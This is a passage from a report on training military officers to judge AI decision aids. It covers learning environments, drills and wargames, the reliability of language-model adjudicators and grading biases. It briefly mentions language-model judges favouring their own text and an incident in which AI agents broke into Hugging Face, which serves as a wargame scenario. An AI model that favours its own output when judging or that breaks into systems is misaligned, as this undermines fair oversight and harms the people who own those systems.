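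Some of the findings probably apply to officers anyway. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as online workers who took the same survey, so rank and experience don't remove basic errors of judgment. Psychologists also found that people revise their beliefs slowly long before AI existed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it. But only 3 percent of those ratings were "advanced," and an officer who has planned convoys for ten years knows far more about routes than these participants knew about physics.

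Such knowledge could make feedback more useful. An experienced officer who learns that a movement plan was wrong may see that the aid ignored a bridge's weight limit, and will check for that error in the next plan. A participant who learns that the AI miscounted some dots can't draw a similar lesson, so in this respect the experiments may underestimate what officers could learn.

In other ways the experiments make learning look too easy. Participants got the right answer within seconds, and nobody could dispute it. The AI they learned to judge so well was wrong in 25 of 50 trials, whereas officers using an aid that is right 95 percent of the time would need about 500 cases to see 25 errors. The relationship between the AI's confidence and its accuracy also stayed the same throughout, while the models behind military tools change every few months.

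These experiments also do not show whether the learning lasts. Each took place in a single session, and none retested people after a delay or with a different aid. The experiment most relevant to staff training is also missing. It would give officers realistic advice with recognizable signs of error, randomly assign who receives feedback, and then measure how often each group accepts right and wrong advice on new cases.

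## Whether exercises are a good place to learn reliance

The people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to judge an AI in minutes because each trial gave them a useful cue and an immediate result. Officers rarely get both during operations. Trainers can supply both in an exercise because they write the scenario and can keep a record of the right answers. But the lessons will help officers only if they also hold for the aid, the tasks and the enemy they face later.

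### Kind and wicked learning environments

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous in the early 20th century for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He predicted typhoid after feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. He got plenty of feedback, but it all confirmed a false belief.

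To explain such failures, Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. They call the learning environment kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Their main example is a manager who learns from past employees how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test to choose among new applicants. The last column of the table applies the same mismatches to an AI aid.

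| Mismatch | Hiring | Reliance on an AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing from the learning | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | An officer never finds out whether overridden advice would have worked |
| Some cases no longer occur | The local university lowers its standards, so the strongest applicants disappear | Officers practice on errors that a newer model no longer makes |
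| People's actions change the results | New employees get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is | A staff gives its best units to the plan that the aid recommended |
| The cue is irrelevant | The manager judges applicants by their looks | An officer judges advice by how well it is written |

More practice reduces the effect of random error, but it may not help with a systematic mismatch. Hogarth and colleagues add that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. The changes between versions of a language model do not follow a pattern that people can learn.

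They advise building kind environments on purpose. When Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the simulated outcomes of a random process one after another, people gave quite accurate answers to probability problems they usually get wrong. A reliance exercise can remove the first mismatch in the table by showing officers whether the advice they overrode was right. Removing every mismatch is harder. The National Academies note that skills should transfer perfectly if training exactly simulates the job, but that it rarely does.

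### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuitive judgment deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met.

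Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as an environment with valid cues despite its uncertainty, because good moves improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it. But an officer who understands warfare may still have no skill at spotting an AI aid's errors. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven ability fractionated expertise. An auditor, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at noticing fraud.

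They also describe a way to find cues that experts use but can't name. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, the researchers turned them into a training program. A military staff could use the same method to interview officers who have caught an AI aid's mistakes, then test on new cases whether the signs those officers mention predict errors.

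### Whether an AI aid's errors can be recognized

The wording of a language model's answer may contain no sign that it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, observe that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, wrong advice was about as persuasive as right advice to people who were unsure of their own answer. If an answer contains no sign of error, officers can't learn to spot the error by reading it, however many scored cases they see. Berger and colleagues cite an argument that many experiments on AI advice have the same problem, because they did not give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer.

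Officers can also use cues other than the wording, such as their own knowledge of the subject and the type of task. The assistant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, for example, was good with pictures and poor at grammar. A model's stated confidence can also help, though not on every kind of task. The most dependable check, when there is time, is to compare the output with its source, such as the original cable.

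Trainers can find out whether a cue is useful before they teach it. Suppose they collect 300 of an aid's cable summaries and find errors in 30, with 18 of the errors in the 60 summaries of long cables and 12 in the other 240. An officer who checks only the summaries of long cables will catch 18 errors, while one who checks 60 summaries at random will catch about six. The trainers should confirm the pattern on new summaries, because with only 30 errors, some cues will seem useful by chance. If no cue does better than random checking, officers should choose what to check by how much harm an error would do.

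The strength of the cue also matters. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people generally find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, but that statistical methods are better at finding weak cues and using them consistently. If the cue is weak, having software flag doubtful summaries may therefore work better than training officers to notice them.

### Three kinds of exercise

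Trainers could score reliance in drills, command-post exercises or free-play wargames. The decision counts below are rough estimates. The wargame figure assumes nine turns a day, as at the Command and General Staff College, with one piece of AI advice per turn.

| | Drill | Command-post exercise | Free-play wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Trainees judge a series of cases with known answers | A staff runs its headquarters while controllers feed it events from a scenario | Opposing sides choose their own moves and umpires rule on the results |
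| Scored decisions per trainee | About 20 an hour | About 20 a day, if trainers record them | About nine a day |
| Feedback | After each case | At a review, hours or days later | After a turn or at the end of the game |
| Cues to AI error | Realistic if the cases come from the aid's actual work | Real tool, invented documents | Real tool and a deceptive enemy, but few repeated patterns |
| Missing from operations | Stakes, other work, an enemy | Stakes, an enemy free to adapt | Stakes, often real-time pressure |

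A drill of 100 cases takes five hours and will contain about ten errors if the aid is right 90 percent of the time. At the same accuracy, a trainee has a 39 percent chance of seeing no errors in one day of the wargame. Only the drill gives trainees enough cases, with quick enough feedback, to learn which cues predict errors. The cases should include errors that the aid has actually made, since errors that trainers invent may have different cues.

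A drill can still fail if trainees can complete it without checking anything. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, distinguishes tasks that people can answer by copying the AI from tasks that require them to check the evidence. If the question is "Is this summary right?", a trainee can simply agree. To require a check, trainers could instead ask which of four changes to the original cable would make the summary wrong. Trattner predicts that people who make such checks, and then read a correct explanation, will be better at judging claims without AI months later, but so far only simulations support this prediction.

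A trainee who has to check every case gets no practice in deciding which ones to check. A drill should therefore include some cases where checking is optional and uses up time or points.

### The nearest military trial

No armed force or defense laboratory seems to have published a trial that trains officers by scoring their decisions to accept or override AI advice. Kahn and colleagues come closest, with what they call the first direct experimental evidence from a military population on automation bias, their term for over-reliance on automated systems.

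In May 2025, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Each cadet completed five practice trials without advice, then ten cases with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most cases, an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer, which could be wrong, and cadets could keep or change their first judgment. The survey took a median of 12 minutes.

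On the easier cases, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These figures are adjusted for several differences between the groups, including accuracy in the practice trials, where cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent. Military education may explain the remaining gap, but so may timing, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets.

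The evidence on under-reliance is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 229 of the 516 easier cases with AI advice. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so only about half of those cases, or 258, can have involved correct advice. For the count to be right, cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes many cases where the cadet had already given the same answer as the AI and had nothing to change.

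Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but in this experiment the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. The cadets could not have discovered this, because the only feedback the study describes came in the practice trials.

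The experiment therefore measured reliance without training it. But it shows that trainers can present and record such decisions quickly, which is most of what a drill requires.

### Command-post exercises

The controllers of a command-post exercise know the facts of their scenario, such as where an enemy battalion is or when an airspace closure begins, so they can score an officer's decisions about those facts. Plans are harder to score because their results depend on rulings that participants may dispute. Twenty scored decisions a day would give each officer 200 over ten days, the length of the 101st Airborne brigade's exercise. Trainers would have to record what the aid advised and what the officer did, then compare both with the scenario.

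Officers usually don't get feedback until a review, when they may no longer remember why they accepted a particular summary. Trainers could send each officer a score at the end of every shift, but officers who know they are being scored may check summaries more than usual.

The main advantage of exercises is that AI advice arrives among other work. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure among the influences on reliance and cites research linking harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. An officer who judges AI advice well in a quiet drill might accept all of it when tired or rushed. Stress can also lead to under-reliance. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. An exercise can reproduce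 fatigue and deadlines, but not the fear of being attacked.

Invented scenarios can also remove some of an aid's typical errors. A model that summarizes a cable about a real country might mix in outdated facts from its training data. It has no such facts about a country the controllers made up, so officers would get no practice catching this mistake.

### Free-play wargames

In a free-play wargame, many decisions lead to one result, and players may draw the wrong lesson from it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) tested this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, a study funded by the Office of Naval Research. They had 26 video game players command a carrier group with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense, and another how many to use for attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and made up to seven decisions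 in each of six games. Each player could therefore receive up to 84 recommendations, but saw only a running score during play and six final scores.

The timing of the defense mattered most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defensive adviser favored sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often kept the same defense and instead delayed their attack, which had much less effect on the score. The study is small, and its "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games. Still, players often corrected the wrong decision, even in a game much simpler than a military one.

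The final score was also a poor guide to the advisers' quality. Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the harder games. Scores tended to be higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by score could have come to trust the worse ones more.

Overriding advice also changes how the enemy and the advisers act for the rest of the game, so nobody sees what the rejected advice would have led to. This is the first mismatch in the hiring example, and trainers can't remove it from free play as they can from a drill.

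A wargame can add an opponent who wants the AI aid to fail. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, points out that attackers in computer security try to make the environment wicked. An enemy might let an aid read accurate radio traffic for a week, then transmit a false order once the staff has learned to trust its summaries. Officers who have only practiced on a fixed set of cases will not have faced this kind of deception, but one or two deceptions in a game are too few to score how well anyone notices them.

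### What each format can teach

Drills are the best place to teach how often the aid is right on each type of task (calibration) and which signs of error are worth checking (discrimination). They can do this only for errors with recognizable signs. Command-post exercises can teach officers to decide what to check when they can't check everything. Trainers can also use these exercises to test whether officers still accept right advice and reject wrong advice as well as they did in the drills. Free-play wargames can teach a staff to plan for an aid that fails or that an enemy has deceived, but they are a poor basis for individual scores. Trainers can collect errors from wargames, establish the correct answers afterwards and use the errors as cases in the next drill.

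## Wargame adjudication as the ground truth for scores

If an AI aid in a wargame recommends moving a brigade by the northern road and the staff agrees, an umpire has to decide whether the brigade gets through. Wargamers call this decision adjudication. Reliance scores depend on it, because trainers can only mark an officer right or wrong according to the umpire's ruling.

### How umpires reach a ruling

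The first modern wargames, in the 1820s, settled fights with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow, according to Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*. Both approaches survive, along with a mixture of the two:

- Rigid adjudication: fixed rules and data produce the result. For example, a table might let attackers who outnumber the defenders three to one win on a die roll of 3 or more.
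- Free adjudication: umpires decide from professional experience.
- Semi-rigid adjudication: the rules produce a result, which the lead umpire may change.

Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, points out that the use of chance is separate from whether adjudication is free or rigid. Umpires who rule freely can still roll a die, and a rigid table can work without one.

Large games usually mix adjudication methods. Global 21, a recent game at the U.S. Naval War College, had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. According to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, simulation software helped work out which ships each side could find and track, while human adjudicators reacted to events as the simulation ran. Staff sometimes have to overrule a simulation that produces an absurd result. Yanoschik,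 of a U.S. Army experimentation branch at Fort Benning, warns that participants lose confidence in the simulation if staff do this without an established procedure.

Language models can now make rulings too. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) described an early system in which players could try moves the game's designer had never programmed. Practitioners still disagree about how far to trust such rulings. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) proposes letting AI draft rulings but leaving the final decision to a person.

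### How often adjudicators agree

Epstein measured how much rulings change when a language model makes them twice. The test used 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Players state their odds of success, and the adjudicator turns those odds into a target number that the player must reach on a 20-sided die. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so only a different ruling could change the outcome. One player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the player needed 9 and got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 with no bonus, so the action failed.

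The table shows how many outcomes changed when the same model ruled on the same actions again.

| AI judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more than this, and nine games are too few to establish a difference that small. The judge's degree of freedom therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

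A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, about one player action in nine, but most of the reversals cancelled out and the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Trainers who checked whether the panel was too harsh or too lenient would have noticed almost nothing. Conclusions based on few rulings were fragile. One of the exercise's findings depended on 15 rulings and changed every time a model ruled again. Another depended on 190 and changed in only one game in one of the repeats. An officer who makes nine scored decisions in a day of wargaming is closer to the case with 15 rulings.

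There is less evidence on human umpires. Epstein found no earlier study that compared these methods while holding everything else constant. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) compared a doctrine-trained model with three human adjudicators on 500 decisions from 25 historical wargames. Average agreement was 0.89 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no rulings split evenly between the two answers, that means agreeing about 94 percent of the time. Agreement may be lower in unfamiliar situations. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common methods become unreliable on novel problems such as information warfare, where umpires have little experience or data.

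The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how many rulings are wrong. If two rulings on a yes-or-no question are each wrong with independent probability e, they will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A 16 percent disagreement rate, like that of Opus 5 under free adjudication, would imply that about 9 percent of rulings are wrong. But this estimate misses any mistake the judge makes every time, so the true figure could be much higher.

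### What wrong rulings do to a score

Suppose a trainee makes the right decision in a share a of yes-or-no cases, and rulings are wrong at random in a share e. Trainers will mark the trainee right when both the decision and the ruling are right, and also when both are wrong. The trainee's apparent accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

When trainers compare two trainees, the first e cancels out, and the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 20 percent of rulings are wrong, the factor is 0.6, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 12 points. For example, a trainee who is truly right 85 percent of the time appears right 71 percent of the time, and one who is truly right 65 percent of the time appears right 59 percent.

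The number of cases needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so shrinking the gap to 0.6 of its size multiplies the number of cases by 1/0.6², or 2.8. Scores closer to 50 percent also vary more by chance, which increases the number by another quarter. The last column shows how many cases each trainee must judge before the gap is twice its standard error.

| Wrong rulings | Factor | Apparent accuracy | Gap | Cases per trainee |
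|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 85% and 65% | 20 points | 36 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 81.5% and 63.5% | 18 points | 48 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 78% and 62% | 16 points | 64 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 71% and 59% | 12 points | 125 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 64% and 56% | 8 points | 298 |

At 20 scored decisions a day, 36 cases take less than two days and 125 take more than six. If half the rulings are wrong, the factor is zero, so adding cases doesn't help.

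Trainers who know the error rate e can recover true accuracy, on average, by subtracting e from the apparent accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2e. The correction doesn't reduce the number of cases they need, and a wrong estimate of e makes the corrected score wrong too. If they assume that 20 percent of rulings are wrong when only 10 percent are, they will correct the better trainee's 78 percent to 97 percent instead of 85 percent.

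Wrong rulings distort measures of over-reliance the most, because wrong advice is usually rare. Take trainee B from the earlier example, whose aid was right in 80 of 100 cases. B accepted 70 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. If 20 percent of rulings are wrong, umpires will label 16 right answers as wrong and 4 wrong answers as right. Of the 32 answers labeled wrong, 16 were actually right. B accepted 18 of the 32, so B seems to accept wrong advice 56 percent of the time, when the true rate is 25 percent. An instructor would probably tell B to be more skeptical. B would also learn the wrong lessons from the feedback on the 16 right answers that were labeled wrong.

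### When the umpire and the aid share an error

Random errors in the rulings at least keep trainees in the right order on average. In the same example, trainee A accepted all the AI's advice and made 80 correct decisions, while trainee B made 85. If 20 percent of the rulings were wrong at random, A would score about 68 and B about 71.

Now suppose the umpire is wrong only when the aid is also wrong. If the umpire endorses 4 of the aid's 20 errors and gets everything else right, A's score rises to 84. B overrode three of those four errors, so B's score falls to 83. A, who showed no judgment, now outscores B even though only 4 percent of the rulings are wrong. If the umpire endorses 16 of the 20 errors, A scores 96 and B scores 77. Adding more cases would make trainers more confident in the wrong ranking.

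Umpires and AI aids can come to share errors in several ways:

- Doctrine: both may assume that an enemy will defend a river crossing because the manuals recommend it. An officer who knows that this enemy fights differently will lose points for overriding the aid.
- Data: the aid and the simulation may read the same outdated bridge database, so a bridge that couldn't carry the brigade in reality carries it in the game.
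- Model: the same language model may give the advice and rule on it. Epstein cites research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showing that language models used as judges tend to favor their own text.

The high agreement between the model and the human adjudicators in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* may therefore mean that both were right or that both had learned the same doctrine.

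The rules can also make an outcome depend on the forecast being scored. Under the rulebook in Epstein's test, a player who claims a 60 percent chance of success must roll at least 9 on a 20-sided die, which 12 of the 20 possible rolls satisfy. A claim of 90 percent lowers the target to 3, which 18 rolls satisfy. Before other adjustments, the chance of success therefore equals whatever the player claimed. If an AI aid supplied the odds, it would look perfectly calibrated however overconfident it was, and officers would lose points for doubting it. This rulebook is unusual in letting the claim set the odds. Epstein notes that the Naval War College's version of rigid adjudication relies on data that don't depend on the player's claim.

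If the umpires and the AI aid share an error, repeating the rulings won't reveal it. Trainers can test for such errors by giving umpires advice that other evidence has shown to be wrong and counting how often they endorse it. Trainers can also hide from the umpires which plan the aid recommended, though this won't help if the umpires and the aid have learned the same mistaken doctrine.

### Substitutes for a ruling

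#### Historical cases

When trainers use historical cases, no umpire has to invent the results. But the record shows only what followed from the choice commanders made, so trainers have to ask about what happened after that choice, such as whether a convoy arrived by Thursday.

Trainees may also recognize the case. An officer who is right 65 percent of the time on unfamiliar cases will score about 79 percent on a set of 20 if they recognize 8 and get all of those right. Wargamers sometimes change the names, places and dates to prevent this, and the Wargame Developments (2019) handbook of game types includes the "disguised scenario". The disguise must also prevent a language model from identifying the battle, because its training data may include histories of it. If the model identifies the battle, it would look better in training than it will in a new war. Trainers could ask the model to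 name the battle before they use the case, and ask trainees afterwards whether they recognized it.

#### Factual questions inside the game

Controllers can score decisions about the known facts of their scenario and leave the rest to umpires. Epstein proposes a similar split for AI evaluations, in which software checks answers that are definitely right or wrong, a judge scores the rest, and the evaluators report how much of the score depends on the judge. If 16 of an officer's 20 decisions concern known facts and umpires get 20 percent of the other four wrong, 4 percent of all rulings are wrong on average. The 20-point gap then shrinks to about 18 points, compared with 12 if umpires ruled on all 20 decisions with the same error rate.

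This is the safest basis for individual scores, but it doesn't test whether an officer can judge a plan as a whole.

#### Several umpires

If three umpires each make independent errors 20 percent of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. These gains disappear when the umpires make the same mistakes. Suppose each umpire is still wrong 20 percent of the time, but all of them are wrong together on 10 percent of cases and their other errors are independent. A majority of three is then wrong 13 percent of the time and a majority of five 11 percent, and adding more umpires cannot bring the majority's error rate below 10 percent.

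Umpires who would otherwise disagree may defer to the highest-ranking person in the room. Mouat (2025) lists "Senior Officer Present" as an adjudication method. In Mouat's own approach, as Epstein describes it, everyone estimates the odds separately, they reveal their estimates at the same time, and the group uses the median.

Epstein's panel gives trainers little reason to discard cases on which the umpires disagree. When the four models differed widely, their ruling departed from the rulebook's result 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent when they nearly agreed. The models could also answer that they were unsure, but never did in 1,511 rulings. Human umpires might be more willing to admit doubt.

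#### Many simulated runs

Staffing a wargame is expensive, so most are run only once or twice. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) points out that AI can run the same scenario thousands of times and show the range of outcomes. If the brigade gets through in 620 of 1,000 runs by the northern road and 540 of 1,000 by the southern, the northern road is the better choice, even if the brigade has bad luck in the game itself. Trainers can leave out cases where the two roads have almost equal success rates.

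Trainers can also use the runs to score stated probabilities more fairly. If an officer gives the northern road a 70 percent chance, a Brier score based on one result will be either 0.09 or 0.49. Trainers can instead compare the 70 percent with the simulated 62 percent, which gives a squared difference of 0.006.

More runs reduce the effect of chance but not errors in the simulation. If the software ignores mud, another 10,000 runs will only make the estimate for a dry road more precise. People are even harder to simulate. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a language model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are. Compton and colleagues report that detailed simulations can also take substantial processing time and require human decisions while they run, and that the new tools in Global 21 needed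 more computers, specialists and space. Thousands of runs are realistic for a simple model of a road march, but much less so for a campaign with human players.

### Whether games should grade anyone

Some wargamers would object to using an umpire's rulings to score officers. Charles Edward Gehrke argues in a 2026 *Naval War College Review* article, quoted at length in CDR Salamander's *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (2026), that games teach officers to recognize threats. In this view, a good game exposes unexamined assumptions. An officer who tries a doubtful plan and discovers why it fails has used the game well, although an umpire would have to mark the plan wrong. Mouat tells players that "you either win or you learn," and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* describes wargames as a safe place to fail. Officers who expect a grade have a reason to choose whatever the umpire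 is likely to approve, so the game may expose fewer of their assumptions.

Daugherty (2026), who directs wargaming at the U.S. Army War College, gives the best reply. As a student, Daugherty wrote a polished analysis of a regional conflict that collapsed within minutes when another student played the enemy. Daugherty concludes that essays show how officers explain a strategy, while games let teachers see how they decide and adapt. Marine Corps University's *Student Assessment and Feedback* policy already includes performance in wargames among the ways that faculty assess students.

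Daugherty's experience supports watching officers play, but not grading them by who wins. An instructor can see that an officer noticed a false assumption and adapted, even if the plan then failed. Downes-Martin's criticism applies to new problems and exploratory games, not to games that teach officers about well-understood situations. Trainers could therefore score only the officers' decisions about facts during the game, not whether the plan succeeded. Officers could still try an unusual plan, though some might play more cautiously knowing that someone was counting their mistakes.

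The Pentagon is moving towards grades with higher stakes. In November 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the senior military colleges to replace subjective seminar grades with standardized wargames and exams at the end of each course, according to *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (Newsroom America, 2026). Colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion will also face a new Joint Warfighter Evaluation, according to *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026) reports that the services may use digital wargames and AI-enabled evaluations for it.

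Wrong rulings would greatly affect who passes such a test. Suppose officers need at least 14 of 20 decisions ruled right to pass. An officer who makes the right decision 85 percent of the time would have about a 2 percent chance of failing if every ruling were correct, and about a 35 percent chance if one ruling in five were wrong at random.

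## Outcome bias and hindsight bias in grading reliance

Even when every ruling is correct, an instructor can grade an officer unfairly. Suppose an AI aid is right 80 percent of the time about whether an airspace is open, the officer has no time to check, and wrongly treating the airspace as open is as bad as wrongly treating it as closed. Accepting the advice is the sound choice every time, but the advice will be wrong one time in five. An instructor who responds to one of those errors by telling the officer to be more skeptical is penalizing the officer for bad luck.

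Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result provides no further information about the quality of the decision. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning what happened, how predictable it was. Outcome bias would lead an instructor to mark down a sound decision to accept AI advice because it turned out badly, and hindsight bias would make the bad result look avoidable.

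### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions and gave them all the relevant information that the decision maker had. In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8 percent of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Of eight students who were asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, although all seven had shown the bias.

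The students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than was in the description, so Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he gambled and won and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Graders who learn whether overridden advice was right could show the same bias.

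Outcome bias can even make people prefer the worse decision maker. In another experiment, students imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The partner drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks makes more sense after a loss than after a win, so a partner who lost the first draw and switched had made the better decision. But when the partner won both draws, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. When the partner lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

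The bypass result was replicated in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed 692 people one version of the case each. Participants rated the doctor's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Unlike the original students, most of them thought the outcome should count. Only 44 leaned toward thinking it should not, and their ratings still differed by 0.75 points between success and failure. An instructor may therefore need to explain why a single result is a poor guide to the quality of a decision, but graders who accept the explanation will probably still be biased.

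### Errors that look obvious afterwards

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some people read only the description, while others also read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. In one group of students, those who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, and those who were told the British won gave it 57 percent. Across all events, reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 points.

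Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average increase was still 9.2 points. When they had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, the increase was 8.7 points. An instructor has to make the same kind of guess when judging what a trainee could have known.

Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. People who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." An odd date in a cable summary may likewise look like an obvious warning to an instructor who knows the date was wrong. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on the same problem among jurors, who can easily see an abnormality on an X-ray after someone has pointed it out and find it hard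 to excuse the radiologist who missed it.

The evidence for hindsight bias is less consistent than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found an effect of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians. Reviews that combine many kinds of experiment found effects in between. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average of 0.39 across 95 studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reported a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias seems to be real but modest, and it varies with the task.

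Trainers can measure hindsight bias in their own exercise. If an instructor thinks a trainee should have caught an error, they can show the same summary to 20 officers who don't know about the error. If only three of them catch it, the trainee's miss was ordinary.

### Luck in a short exercise

Suppose two trainees each make the best choice the available information allows, but the first trainee's choices succeed 80 percent of the time and the second's 70 percent. The first may have a more reliable aid or know more about the subject. The table shows how often the second will have at least as many successes as the first, assuming the cases are independent.

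| Cases per trainee | Chance that the 70% trainee does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 6% |

A day in a command-post exercise provides about 20 scored decisions, so an instructor who compared these two trainees by results would fail to rank the better one higher about three times in ten. Large classes also produce striking failures by chance. If 30 officers each make 20 choices with an 80 percent chance of success, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one will fail eight times or more. That officer is likely to get the most attention in the debrief, despite doing nothing different from the others.

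The label "over-reliance" can mislead in the same way. It covers every acceptance of wrong advice, including those that were sound when the officer made them. If the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, an officer who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones and accepts them all will be marked as over-reliant 20 times. That count shows poor judgment only if someone who made the best use of the available cues would have had a lower one.

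### Blame for accepting and for overriding

Most of the research on blame for using AI advice concerns doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 Americans to imagine being jurors in a case about a cancer patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

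| Raters | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

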